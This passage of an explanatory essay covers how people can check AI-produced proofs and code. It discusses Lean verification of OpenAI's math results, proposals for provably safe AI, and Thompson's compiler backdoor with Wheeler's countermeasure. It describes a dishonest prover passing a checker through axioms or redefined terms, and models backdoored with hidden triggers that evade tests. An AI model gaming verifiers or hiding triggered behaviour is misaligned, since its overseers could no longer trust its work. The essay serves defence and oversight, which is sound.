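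That is what one would expect if the Lean proofs worked, but it is weak evidence by itself. The three papers shared one mistake, and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so a mistake placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among those. The way the kernel works is a better reason for confidence in the checked results.

Readers depend on experts to assess the unchecked manuscripts, which are the majority. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. The same article quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell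 University, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

A Lean proof also does not show that the theorem is new or important, as Techno-Science notes. Nor does it show how the model found the proof. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

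The most serious gap is between the theorem in Lean and the theorem on the page. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and released a Lean proof with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the Lean proof does not verify the argument in the paper.

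Even the statement of a theorem can be mistranslated. Contributors to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, are asked to report and correct statements that differ from their intended meaning. The kernel cannot find these mistakes because it has no access to that meaning.

A dishonest prover could write a Lean file that compiles only because it assumes the theorem as an axiom or gives a familiar term an easier meaning. In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written proof just because it compiles, and proposes keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using other programs to confirm that the finished proof establishes exactly those statements. A person then has to read only the statements and the definitions they depend on.

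When outsiders have nothing to check, they have to trust people again. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, leaving everyone else with only the word of OpenAI and the committee.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

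Some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs of this kind. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. They proposed that computer chips, drones and machines that make DNA should run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with safety rules. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

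Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of neural networks are too messy for anyone to prove much about them directly. They suggest training a network to learn a skill, then using other AI tools to extract what it has learned as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that only mathematical proof can guarantee control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a hostile superintelligence might find it. This reasoning holds for the computer as a mathematical object. But the proof that a system is safe might be too long for anyone to find or check, so the lack of a known proof does not mean the system is dangerous.

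*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal in more detail. Its first argument for proofs is that tests can miss hidden behaviour. Someone could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger, and make the trigger cryptographically hard to find. The model would pass every known-answer test that did not include the trigger.

Their alternative has three parts. A *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *verifier*, here a piece of software, produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee may be a full proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

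Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as preventing a robot from colliding with things or keeping a drone within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes much harder for general-purpose systems. Their example is a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

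The world model is the other weak point. Suppose it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. By a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, a system correctly proved safe in the model over 1,000 steps is then safe in reality with probability at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised similar doubts before either proposal appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real system would keep to a formal version of a goal such as treating people safely, unless its design needed an impossible amount of computation.

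Dalrymple and colleagues answer the point about physics by noting that today's theories are extremely accurate in everyday conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that physics alone is not enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous to people, for instance, because that depends on facts about human cells. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a range of things people might do and that the proof cover all of them. The proof then doesn't depend on predicting which of these people will do, but the wider the range, the fewer systems will pass.

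One of their broader replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage because the principal can have outsiders examine written assumptions.

The other reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world. But a principal cannot use an accurate model inside an untrusted system without being able to read it. If AI systems write the world model for people to use, the principal needs a reason to believe that the model is correct, and relying on the approval of other AI systems would be circular again. One option that Dalrymple and colleagues consider is to have human experts audit the whole model, which gives the principal a sound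 basis for trust from outside the AI systems as long as the experts can understand the model.

Since then, progress has been fastest in finding proofs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said that AI could not yet write verified code and proofs at the scale they needed. The best result they cited was a system that had proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems, all of which people had already proved. Three years later, models were writing machine-checked proofs of previously unsolved problems.

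Better provers make it easier to verify a payments program against a clear rule, but they do not establish whether the rule is right. Reservoir's *Tau Ceti*, a library of formal mathematics, divides the work in a similar way. AI systems write everything in it, while people direct and review the plans for what it should contain. If nobody can state the rule formally, the principal has to rely on human judgement, perhaps aided by a debate.

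### A compiler that hides its own trap

A proof checker is a program, so the principal also has to trust whatever translates its code into a form a computer can run. People write programs as *source code*, which they can read, and a *compiler* translates it into an *executable*, which the computer runs and few people inspect. The compiler is also a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with the old one.

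Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to abuse this in his Turing Award lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, planted a trap in three steps:

1. He added an instruction to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it would insert extra code that accepted a password of his choosing.
2. He added a second instruction. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it would insert both instructions into the result.
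3. He compiled this source code once, installed the executable as the official compiler, and deleted both instructions from the source.

After that, the source code of the login program and the compiler contained no trace of the trap. But anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source had to use the installed one, which put both instructions back. *Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson has confirmed he carried out the attack inside his organisation. Someone noticed it only because a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

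A trapped compiler could do the same to a proof checker, making it accept one particular false proof. Reading all 300 lines of the checker's source would not reveal the trap. Rebuilding the compiler with itself and comparing the two executables would not help either, because this test relies on the compiler being tested, and a trapped compiler reproduces itself exactly.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out trusting nearly any computer, since hardly anyone can write their own compiler, operating system and chip instructions.

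### Rebuilding the compiler through a second one

David A. Wheeler showed that a principal can do better. The method that Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, analysed had first appeared in a short online post by Henry Spencer in 1998. In the simplest case, the supplier built the suspect compiler from its own source code. The principal needs that source code and a second compiler for the same language, and proceeds as follows:

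1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new executable. Its bytes will differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave as the source code says.
2. Use this new executable to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result of the second step with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

If the suspect is clean, the two executables should be identical, because both come from the same source code and the compilers that produced them behave the same way, even though their own bytes differ. If the suspect contains a trap, the executables will not match, because the trap is not in the source code and the second compiler would not be expected to add it.

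Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. Another was a small compiler that a different researcher had corrupted in Thompson's way. The rebuilt version of this compiler matched the clean version exactly and differed from the corrupted one.

A mismatch can occur even if nobody inserted malicious code. The compiler must produce the same output every time it receives the same input, and Wheeler found that many organisations do not keep enough records to repeat their own builds. Someone still has to read the source code for malicious instructions after a match, which shows only that the executable corresponds to that source code.

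The check depends mainly on the second compiler not containing a matching trap. The second compiler can be slow, full of errors or even malicious, as long as none of this affects the rebuilding of the suspect compiler. To fool the comparison, an attacker would have to plant a trap in the second compiler that recognised the suspect's source code and had exactly the same effect on the result.

An attacker has to corrupt compilers in advance, so the principal can make this very difficult by choosing the second compiler later, picking an old one or writing one in secret. The principal can also repeat the process with several compilers, and any one without the matching trap will expose the suspect compiler. As with reviewers, extra compilers add much less protection if the same AI model wrote them all. Wheeler compares a successful match to a legal proof, not a mathematical one, because the principal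 usually has good reasons to accept the premise but can't prove it.

The method is harder to apply to hardware. Thompson warned that a trap in the instructions built into a chip would be almost impossible to detect, and Wheeler notes that checking whether two chips are identical is much harder than comparing two files. Proofs allow a simpler precaution. A proof is only text, and a checker can be short enough for several people to write their own and run them on machines from different manufacturers. A false proof would get through only if, in every case, the checker or its machine failed on it.
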